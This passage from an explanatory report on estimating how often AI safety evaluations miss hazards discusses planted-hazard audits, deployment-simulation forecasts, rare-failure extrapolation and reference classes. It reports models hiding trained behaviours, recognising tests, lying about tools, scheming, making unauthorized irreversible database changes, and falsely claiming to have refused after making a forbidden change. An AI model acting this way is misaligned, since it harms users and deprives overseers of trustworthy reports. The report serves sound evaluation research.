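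Sensitivity and specificity are also estimates, which adds uncertainty to the corrected rate. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) applied the correction to a survey in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. The correction lowered the estimated rate from 5.3% to 2.4%, but the standard error of the corrected rate was 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the specificity, which was estimated in a separate study that included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The correction can also give a negative number, as Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) point out in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*. If our evaluator's test had flagged only 5% of models, the estimate would have been −8%. A negative estimate means that chance has produced unusually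 few flags or that the assumed accuracy is wrong.

The correction formula doesn't help when a test never flags anything. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 separate defects. With no flags and no false alarms, the formula gives a defect rate of zero for any sensitivity above zero, and is undefined if the sensitivity is zero. Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to how the company had built the check. In a larger set of 220 conversations, an AI judge had noted a suspected bug in 125, but the check did not use those notes and failed a conversation only for a crash or a broken hard-coded rule. A developer whose tests have never flagged a model can't conclude from that record that hazards are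 rare.

### Planting hazards to measure sensitivity

Measuring sensitivity requires models that are known to be hazardous. Most known hazards are ones that some test has already found, so a test's success on them will exaggerate how well it finds the rest. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by having people read every transcript. In an earlier batch, the automatic check had caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that the readers found, a sensitivity of 22% (95% confidence interval 6% to 55%). Nobody can search a general-purpose model that thoroughly, because there is no limit to what people might ask it to do.

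Researchers can instead train a known bad behaviour into some models, leave others clean, and give them all to auditors who don't know which are which. The share of planted behaviours the auditors find estimates their sensitivity, and the share of clean models they clear estimates their specificity.

In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Because all four teams examined the same model, this result does not show that audits find 75% of hazards. Even three successes on four separate models would have left a confidence interval from about 19% to 99%. The success rate of teams with fuller access may also not apply to an outside tester who can only query a model.

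Later work uses more models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has 56, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or excessive deference to the user. Asking a model directly does not reveal its behaviour. The researchers also built an AI agent to audit the models, and its success varied greatly with the training method. Its average success rate over all 56 would therefore depend on the mix of easy and hard cases. If auditors found 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, an even mix would give a sensitivity of 60%, which would be wrong for both kinds.

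The auditors' instructions can also change the result. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) told its AI auditor that a model might have no planted behaviour. This precaution is useful because auditors who know that every model has a hazard can't raise a false alarm about a clean one. But the auditor was also told to commit to the most likely hidden behaviour even if the evidence was weak. This probably raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, so both figures should come from auditors with the same instructions.

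A sensitivity estimate will go out of date as methods improve. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to bring out planted behaviours by training a model slightly further on a small, fixed set of examples. The method worked in controlled settings where the auditors did not know what triggered the behaviour, but researchers have not yet compared it with other auditing methods. An auditor who adopts such a method will need to measure the sensitivity of her audit again.

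Planted hazards may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers tend to plant behaviours they can describe in a sentence and recognise, whereas a natural hazard could be something nobody has thought to look for. Auditors also know they are in an exercise, and may search harder than in a routine evaluation.

Planted hazards may be harder to find than natural ones. *AuditBench* trained its models not to confess, but perhaps nobody has trained a model to hide its skill at virology, so ordinary questions could reveal it. A planted behaviour may also appear only in one narrow kind of task, while a natural ability could show up in many. Many planted hazards are tendencies, such as disloyalty, rather than abilities, so success at finding them is weak evidence that evaluators are right when they conclude a model can't help to build a weapon. To test such conclusions, researchers could train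 models in a harmless skill that resembles the dangerous one and see whether the usual capability tests reveal it.

The strength of the hazard matters as well. An early formal treatment, by Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, places danger on a single scale. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level of danger that any test detects. If a model's true level is $y_t$ and the threshold that matters is $y^*$, the chance of detecting that the model has crossed it is

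$$1 - \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right),$$

where $r(u)$ is the rate at which the tests detect danger around level $u$. The further a model is past the threshold, the more opportunities the tests have to reveal it, and the exponential term is the chance that they all fail to.

Suppose $r$ is 1.2 per unit of danger everywhere. The tests then detect 30% of models that are 0.3 units past the threshold, 70% of those one unit past it and 91% of those two units past it. The 30% and 70% sensitivities in the earlier examples could therefore come from the same tests, applied to models that are not equally dangerous.

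Bova and colleagues assume that tests never make a model look more dangerous than it is, so their model can't be used to study false alarms. Their model also doesn't determine $r$ for real evaluations. Researchers could estimate it by planting the same hazard at several strengths. If they planted only strong hazards, they would overestimate the tests' sensitivity to a new model that has just crossed a threshold, and so underestimate the chance that such a model is hazardous after it passes.

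## Tests of methods that forecast failure rates

No one has published a forecast of how many safety verdicts will fail. The closest tests are of forecasts for rates of behaviour within a single model, such as how often it will misbehave in conversation, not for the share of models that fail. These studies matter because the researchers compared their forecasts with outcomes, and some of the forecasts were badly wrong.

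### Replaying old conversations through a new model

OpenAI's estimate of how often GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy came from replaying old conversations. The company calls this method Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
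2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix the instructions that an AI grader will follow for each kind of misbehaviour, and count how often the grader finds it. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The researchers tested the method on the reasoning versions of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tools. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before release, then improved the simulation and froze new forecasts on April 20, 2026, after release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the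 next day, so the outcomes could not have influenced the forecasts. However, OpenAI did not have those new forecasts when it decided to release the model.

The forecast and the outcome both depend on the same grader, so they can agree even if it misses half of a model's lies.

OpenAI already had a set of difficult prompts, taken from past conversations in which models had misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with these prompts on kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next. Across three releases, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to the extremism prompts, so they predicted neither a rise nor a fall, and the researchers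 counted each tie as a miss. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also compared predicted and actual rates across 60 pairs of a behaviour and a release. The rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, for example, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

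A correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others in every model. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both fabricated facts in more than 250 of every 100,000 replies, and both produced extremist content in fewer than five. The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.87 for a forecast that it would behave exactly like GPT-5.2, and about 0.88 for the simulation.

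### Competing with the last model's rate

Williams and colleagues preregistered a prediction that the simulation would beat a forecast of no change, but it did not. Although it was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, its average score was no better (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time. The researchers had also recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, an error that helped the simulation. Even before they corrected their errors, the simulation's advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.20).

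The table shows some of the forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

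The simulation did better where behaviour had changed more. Its forecasts were more accurate than the previous model's rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, including lying about tools, which became three times as common. They were more accurate for only 3 of the 9 behaviours whose rate changed less. When little has changed, the previous model's rate is hard to improve on, and a simulation adds its own errors.

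That would be a good reason to use the simulation if a developer knew in advance which rates would change, but she knows only which ones the simulation forecasts will change. Based on the published rates, the simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5-fold for eight behaviours and was more accurate than the old rate for four of them. Eight cases are too few to be conclusive, but they give her no reason to prefer the simulation whenever it forecasts a large change.

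The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about three. The simulation also wrongly predicted that the behaviour would become rarer.

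To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own past conversations. The model and conversations were the same as in real use, so any difference in the rates had to come from chance or a mismatch between the simulation and the live product. This mismatch caused most of the largest errors. Without it, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the mismatch arose mainly because the simulation used different software from ChatGPT to generate replies, which they have since fixed. Forecasts for later models will test this explanation.

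The method can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody had thought to measure. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that a search of simulated replies would have exposed it before release. But this was a retrospective test on one fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, they searched about 700,000 real conversations and found nothing new. They calculate that the search would have found any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred in at least 0.003% of conversations, assuming it never misses a kind that appears ten times.

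Replaying the work of an agent that edits files and runs programs is much harder than replaying a chat. Letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had another AI model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They then showed an AI judge a real ending and a simulated ending to the same session, and asked which was real. At first, the judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time and a database of past tool responses. A convincing imitation should help forecasts, although fooling a judge is easier than predicting a failure rate.

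### How often models recognise a test

A test gives a poor forecast if the model recognises it and behaves differently. Williams and colleagues measured recognition by showing GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asking whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional evaluations as evaluations, depending on the kind of evaluation, and 5.4% of real conversations. OpenAI reports 5.1% for simulated conversations.

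The clues that a conversation was a test were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested during one, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning. In two groups of tests for scheming and cheating, the model wrote that someone was evaluating its alignment in 1.2% and 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about oversight in some way in 62% and 76% of runs in the same two groups, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. A low rate of misbehaviour in such a test is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave when it believes nobody is checking.

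Realistic conversations reduce this problem for everyday misbehaviour, but few users ask for help with a biological weapon. Evaluators therefore still have to ask a model directly to learn whether it could give that help, and the model may recognise the request as a test. OpenAI describes Deployment Simulation as a complement to adversarial testing.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Deployment Simulation requires private conversations, which outside testers rarely have. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users had received free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, and compared the rates of misbehaviour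 in those replies with the rates in real use.

Forecasts from WildChat, a set of old public conversations, were rough, with about 95% falling within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Williams and colleagues compared WildChat with OpenAI's recent conversations on three of the models and found average errors of a factor of 2.44 and 1.75, respectively. The WildChat forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more often, compared with 50% for guessing.

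Sheahan and Carroll identified six categories of behaviour connected with using tools or carrying out long tasks. Forecast errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and about two-thirds of the chats the researchers used had no more than two messages from the user. An outside tester could use WildChat to check a developer's figures for hateful content, but would need newer data for AI agents.

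### Forecasting the worst query

Replaying conversations also fails to measure rare events. OpenAI's experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that the method loses resolution as events become rarer. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. If the failure is severe enough, developers need to predict it before they have observed it.

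*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) forecasts failure rates using the *elicitation probability* of a query, which is the chance that a model complies with it. For example, if a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times out of 1,000 and complies once, the request's elicitation probability is about 0.1%. A tester who sends the request once will almost certainly see a refusal, but the probability shows how close the model is to failing.

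Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. In a deployment of $n$ queries, the worst one will have a probability of roughly $Q(n)$. Jones and colleagues found that, for the riskiest queries,

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are positive constants that depend on the model and the kind of query. To estimate them, the researchers convert each probability $p$ into a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$. The scores should then lie on a straight line when plotted against $\ln n$. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the size of the deployment.

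Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 queries, the one-in-100 query has a 6-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, and the one-in-1,000 query has a 0.25% chance. If $Q$ is this chance, the values of $-\ln Q$ are about 12 and 6, so a tenfold increase in the number of queries halves the value. It should fall to 3 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.5 for the worst of 100,000, which correspond to chances of 5% and 22%. The model could therefore refuse every request in the test and still have about a one-in-five chance of giving a harmful answer to the worst query in a deployment of 100,000 queries.

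Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models, with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most experiments, they measured the chance that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence or keyword. This is quick to compute, but a model can give a harmful answer in many other ways.

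| Result for the worst query | Extending the line from the ten highest scores | Fitting a bell curve to all the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on a logarithmic scale | 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50) | 2.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 250) |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An error factor of 50 is large, although many of these probabilities were so small that the average absolute error was below 0.02. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives a higher figure of 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

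A deployment with many queries can be likely to produce a harmful answer even if each query is very unlikely to get one. For example, if 100,000 queries each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. The researchers' forecasts of this overall chance were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they extended the line from 1,000 queries, and by 2.5 when they fitted a bell curve.

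These tests were easier than forecasting a real deployment. They extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, and the test queries came from the same source as the deployment queries. An AI model wrote each set of queries by following one instruction about one substance, so the queries may have been more alike than real users' requests.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later tried the method on real prompts that WildChat marks as toxic. For eleven open models, they forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. Every forecast was too low, by a factor of about 60 in an example they chose to illustrate a large error.

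Such errors can occur when the scores don't follow a straight line. If they rise faster than the line beyond the range of the test, the forecast will be too low. The deployment may also contain a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. If a model's responses to ordinary prompts give little information about its responses to such attacks, no method that uses only ordinary prompts can forecast the worst case.

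Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself until its worst failures follow the line. In one small model, this cut the forecast's squared error on the toxic prompts to about a third and hardly changed the model's other behaviour. They warn that training a model to score well on a risk measure can make the measure less useful, because the model may learn to fail in ways the measure does not detect.

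### Damage that happens only sometimes

An evaluator can miss a failure even when she tries the right task, because a model may do the task safely one time and cause damage the next. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, measured how often this happens. Nine models worked on 20 customer-service and IT tasks, each with a fresh copy of a company's database. Most models did each task 8 or 16 times, and there were 2,128 runs in total. After each run, software compared the database with its original state to check whether the model had made an unauthorized, irreversible change.

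No model caused damage in every run of any task. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, caused damage in 5 of 32 runs of a task in which it was supposed to wait for a board's approval before making a change. At that rate, a single run would miss the problem 84% of the time, and an evaluator would need about 18 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

In the main set, 13 combinations of model and task produced damage. A single run would have missed that damage 80% of the time on average, which is a sensitivity of 20%. In five more combinations, from models that Khurdi had kept aside to confirm the result, a single run would have missed the damage 57.5% of the time. Five was too few to count as confirmation, because Khurdi had decided in advance to require at least eight.

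These percentages do not apply to an agent's everyday work, because Khurdi designed the tasks to cause damage often but not always. Khurdi concludes that testing before deployment cannot certify an agent, but the results support a narrower conclusion, that running each task once is not enough. Eighteen runs would probably have exposed the problem with Opus 4.6, but detecting a fault that appears in one run in a thousand would take about 3,000.

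Repeating a task does not help if the grader misreads the results. In 12 of its 16 runs of the approval task, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change but wrote that it had refused. A grader who accepted that statement would have recorded 12 safe refusals. Failure rates from AI graders that read only a model's replies could contain the same error.

### Early-warning tests and scored predictions

Some evaluators test for a *precursor*, a simpler ability that should appear before the dangerous one. Apollo Research did this for *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users. In May 2024 it built tests of whether a model could reason about its own situation and keep track of what others knew. In December 2024 it published tests of scheming itself. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compares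 the two sets of results for 22 models, each run 100 times on every test.

The precursor tests were poor predictors. The easy versions, which gave the model hints, were somewhat useful, but the hard versions were uninformative or misleading. In one hard test, the model had to write an email containing a certain word without knowing that a filter would garble it. Even very capable models often failed to check their output and scored zero. An evaluator who took that zero to mean a model was far from being able to scheme could have been badly wrong.

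Apollo Research also looked for a safe cut-off, a precursor score below which no model would do well on the scheming tests. The cut-offs that worked were often almost trivial, and the researchers judged the error rates unacceptable for high-risk decisions. They describe the study as small and informal. The scheming tests also partly measured whether a model was willing to scheme, which a test of ability might not predict. Still, before developers conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability because it lacks the precursor, they should check that the precursor has predicted that ability in other models.

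Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* proposes a regular check called a *prediction evaluation*. A developer submits a model and its test results to a regulator. The regulator prepares new tests of the same general kind and describes them to the developer, but doesn't let the developer run them. For each test, the developer predicts whether the model will succeed. The regulator then runs the tests and scores the predictions. If the predictions are little better than chance, the regulator can ask for more testing or closer monitoring, or refuse to approve the model.

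What counts as chance matters, because if the model fails nine of every ten new tests, someone who always predicts failure will be right 90% of the time without understanding anything. Chan suggests comparing the developer with a control group who know only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it. The group's accuracy would serve as a baseline, as the last model's rate did in the study of Deployment Simulation, and would show how much the developer's detailed knowledge adds.

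The scoring rule also affects what developers predict. A regulator may want to penalise underestimates of dangerous abilities more than overestimates, but a developer could then protect its score by overestimating everything. Chan suggests also grading the reasoning behind the predictions, or penalising developers who overestimate repeatedly.

Chan also considers running more tests instead of making predictions. This would be simpler for the situations those tests cover, but nobody can test every situation. A developer who can predict new results is more likely to be right about the situations that remain.

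### From conversations to models

Many evaluations find no failures at all, which does not mean that the failure rate is zero. If each case fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is very close to $-3$. Statisticians call it the *rule of three*.

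| Cases with no failure | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.003% |

With 100,000 conversations, Sheahan and Carroll could rule out a true rate much above 0.003% for any kind of misbehaviour that never appeared. A regulator who has seen 30 models without a failure can rule out only a failure rate above about 10%, though the true rate may be far lower. Replaying another million conversations with one of those models would not help, because she would still have only 30 models. Deployment Simulation has the same limitation, because its 60 checked forecasts come from only three releases.

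Even the 10% bound assumes that every failure becomes known and that the models fail independently. If only a third of false negatives are discovered during the follow-up period, 30 models with no public reversal are compatible with almost 30% of the verdicts being wrong, and correlation between the models' failures would weaken the evidence further. The regulator would need 300 models without a failure to lower the bound to 1%. At 20 models a year, that would take 15 years, and the oldest models in her record might have little in common with the one awaiting approval.

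## Choosing the group a model is compared with

The regulator could compare the new model with a narrower group of similar ones instead of using 15 years of records. That group would be more relevant but would contain fewer failures to learn from. She could also choose this group in several ways, and each might give a different failure rate. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. John Venn discussed it in 1866, and Hans Reichenbach later recommended using the narrowest group for which good statistics exist.

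### One model, three failure rates

Suppose a developer has just issued a reassuring verdict on the cybersecurity of a new model, Model X. A forecaster looks up three groups of earlier verdicts.

| Group of earlier verdicts | Failed | Failure rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same developer | 1 of 20 | 5% | 1% to 24% |
| Models of similar capability | 5 of 25 | 20% | 9% to 39% |
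| Cybersecurity verdicts | 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |

The intervals come from Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a proportion. Chance could easily explain the difference between 5% and 20%, but not the difference between 5% and 60%. Reichenbach's advice doesn't help here, because none of the groups lies inside another and no earlier verdict belongs to all three. He thought a forecaster in this position should draw no conclusion until she has data on the overlap.

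That may be too strict. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses a rodeo where only 10 of the 1,000 people attending paid. Ten of the 1,000 were former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former Scout. The chance that he failed to pay seems to be 99% if we group him with everyone at the rodeo, 10% with the former Scouts and 33% with the Canadians. But the counts show that he paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians would make 11 people who paid, and only ten did, so one of them must be both a Scout and a Canadian, and only Alfred is both.

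*A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem* argues more generally that a forecaster can often reach a reasonable conclusion without data on the overlap. The counts for Model X don't settle its case, but she could combine them if she assumes that the three features are unrelated to one another, both among verdicts that fail and among verdicts that hold. Each group then multiplies the overall odds of failure by its own odds divided by the overall odds. If the groups' odds are $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$, and the odds among all verdicts are $o$, the odds for Model X are

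$$o \times \frac{o_1}{o} \times \frac{o_2}{o} \times \frac{o_3}{o} = \frac{o_1 o_2 o_3}{o^2}.$$

If 12 of 60 verdicts have failed overall, this calculation gives Model X a 24% chance of failure. If 12 of 120 have failed, it gives 62%, because the 20% failure rate among similarly capable models is then twice the overall rate instead of equal to it. However, the assumption is doubtful. If cybersecurity verdicts fail often mainly because they tend to concern very capable models, the calculation counts the same cause twice.

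*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) describes a similar problem, in which a student, Karl, is about to take a statistics exam. A forecaster could use the rate at which Karl fails other exams or the rate at which other students fail statistics. Both are defensible, but neither accounts for Karl's ability and the exam's difficulty together. A developer's record across several kinds of risk is like Karl's record on other exams, and the record of cybersecurity verdicts across developers is like other students' record in statistics. Dawid notes that a forecaster could in principle use all the results, but the method needs advanced mathematics and is hard to carry out.

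Disagreement over which group to use matters less when there are many forecasts to check. Roth and Tolbert propose treating the cases on which two methods disagree as a separate group. Suppose two forecasters, one using developers' records and the other using capability, disagree about 40 future verdicts. One gives each verdict a 5% chance of being a failure and expects two failures, while the other gives each 20% and expects eight. If seven of the 40 are failures, the forecaster who expected two has good reason to raise her probabilities. Six verdicts would be weak evidence, because the forecasters would expect 0.3 and 1.2 failures. Even 40 verdicts would be less informative if the failures shared a cause.

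### Models more capable than any before

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models of its time. One might object that such a model lies outside every past group, so past failure rates are not evidence about it. For example, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, none of the company's earlier models had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

Forecasting from past data would be impossible if the group had to match the new case in every respect. Roth and Tolbert make this point about life insurance, where no other person is identical to the customer in every way. Insurers still forecast deaths, using people who are similar in a few important ways.

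A forecaster can compare a new frontier model with earlier models that were also the most capable yet when they came out, and count how often evaluators' verdicts on them were wrong. If 3 of 15 such verdicts failed, 20% is a reasonable starting point for the next one, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 45%. Even if the new model poses a hazard that no earlier model had, the rate still shows how often a new level of capability has surprised evaluators.

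Dawid explains that it is enough for her to treat the 16 models as *exchangeable*, meaning that the probability she gives to a pattern of failures depends on how many models fail, not on which ones. She may know that the models differ, as long as she can't tell which ones are more likely to fail.

But she may have information that means this condition doesn't hold. Suppose the failure rates in three successive generations were 10%, 20% and 30%. The average is 20%, but if the trend continues, the next generation's rate will be 40%. With few failures in each generation, she can't be sure the trend is real, so she might use a figure between 20% and 40%. The objection about frontier models is therefore a good reason to widen a forecast's range and look for trends, but not to ignore the record.

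### Whether one model has its own risk

Every rate so far describes a group. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that probabilities are always conditional on something. On his view, Model X's verdict has one probability of failing given its developer and another given its risk domain, but no further probability that depends on nothing. He concedes that this doesn't settle which probability should guide our beliefs.

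On the day of the verdict, Model X either has the hazard or doesn't, so an 8% chance of a false negative describes the forecaster's knowledge, not the model. More information could move the figure towards 0% or 100%. Dawid also concludes that objective individual risks don't exist. He would judge a forecaster by her calibration, including in subgroups that a critic picks out using the same information she had.

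Jonathan Fuller has argued that doctors should treat a probability for one patient as a degree of belief, which avoids some of these problems. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that this misidentifies the issue. A forecaster who calls her 8% a degree of belief still has to decide which records to base it on.

Individual risks may exist and still be impossible to estimate. Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, imagine two populations of offenders. In one, every person has a 60% chance of committing violence again. In the other, 60% are certain to do so and 40% never will. If a researcher picks two people at random from either population, there is a 36% chance that both reoffend, a 48% chance that exactly one does, and a 16% chance that neither does. She can't tell which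 population she is studying from one outcome per person, however many people she follows. She would need several outcomes from the same person.

Individual risk is easier to measure for an AI model than for a person, because a tester can run the same model on the same task many times, as Khurdi did. The risk is the share of runs that cause damage. But running the model again doesn't provide a second, independent answer to whether its verdict was right.

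### The dispute over predicting violence

Courts and psychiatrists have argued for years about using group rates to judge one person. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide scores offenders on a fixed list of facts and places each in one of nine risk categories. In one dataset, 192 of 618 offenders were violent again. None of the 11 offenders in the lowest category were, compared with 41 of 116 (35%) in the fifth and all nine in the highest.

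In 2007 Hart, Michie and Cooke argued that such rates give very little information about any one offender. For the fifth category, they gave a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 44% for the group and 3% to 91% for an individual. They concluded that the individual margins of error made the results "virtually meaningless". By the same argument, the 20% rate for models with Model X's capability would become a range of 1% to 87%, and any base rate would be useless for a decision about one model.

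They obtained the individual interval from Wilson's formula,

$$\frac{\hat\theta + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the share of the group that reoffended, $n$ is the number of people in the group, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the individual interval they kept $\hat\theta$ at 35% but changed $n$ from 116 to 1.

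In *Avoiding errors about 'margins of error'*, a letter to the same journal, Mossman and Sellke (2007) replied that the formula means nothing when $n$ is set to 1. A sample of one can't contain 35% of a reoffender, because one person either reoffends or doesn't. Imrey and Dawid add that changing $n$ can't turn an estimate of a group's average into an estimate for one member. In their view, it is a mistake even to call the interval for one person's own risk very wide, because no such interval exists without repeated outcomes for that person or further assumptions.

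Hart, Michie and Cooke conceded some faults in their method but said these did not affect their conclusion. They argued that a group's interval applies to each member only if the categories sort people perfectly by risk, and that nobody believes they do. They are right that people in one category probably differ. But Mossman and Sellke point out that if we know only someone's category, differences we can't identify give us no reason to treat that person differently from the others in it.

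Their letter also explains how to use the group's interval when a policy sets a maximum acceptable risk. If that limit lies outside the interval, knowing the group's true rate would almost certainly not change the decision. If the limit lies inside, the decision may be wrong, but it is still sensible to base it on whether the estimated rate is above or below the limit.

*From Group Data to Useful Probabilities* (Mossman, 2015) makes the case with a story about two sisters who inherit nine jars of pennies. They bet on whether the next penny from a jar comes from the Denver mint, and a winning ticket pays $1. After 618 draws, their results match the offender data exactly. For the fifth jar, a ticket is worth about 35 cents. A sister who refused to name a price because one draw is unpredictable would be ignoring 116 earlier draws. She only has to decide what the bet is worth, which doesn't require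 predicting the next penny.

The story also shows how to learn from neighbouring groups. Mary treats each jar separately. She adds half a Denver penny and half a penny from elsewhere to each count, so when none of 11 pennies drawn came from Denver, she estimates 4% instead of zero. For the fourth jar, where 19 of 111 pennies came from Denver, she would pay about 17 cents for a ticket. Kathy has heard that the share of Denver pennies changed steadily over the years, so she fits a trend through all nine jars. She estimates that the fourth jar's share is between 16% and 24%, and would gladly buy a ticket at Mary's price.

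Imrey and Dawid did the same with the real offenders, using the trend across categories to narrow the interval for the fifth category from 27–44% to 27–35%. This let them distinguish five levels of risk, whereas Hart, Michie and Cooke had distinguished only three. A forecaster with few AI failures to study could use a trend across capability levels in the same way, but her estimates would be wrong if risk did not change smoothly with capability.

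The critics are right about the statistics, and a group's rate can guide a single decision. A better reason for caution is that the rate may come from the wrong population. Mossman agrees that offenders with the same score reoffend at different rates in different places, even when the score ranks offenders equally well in each place. Imrey and Dawid add that rates can go out of date as society changes. Likewise, a score might still rank AI models by risk correctly after the failure rate for each score has changed.

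### Formulas and expert judgment

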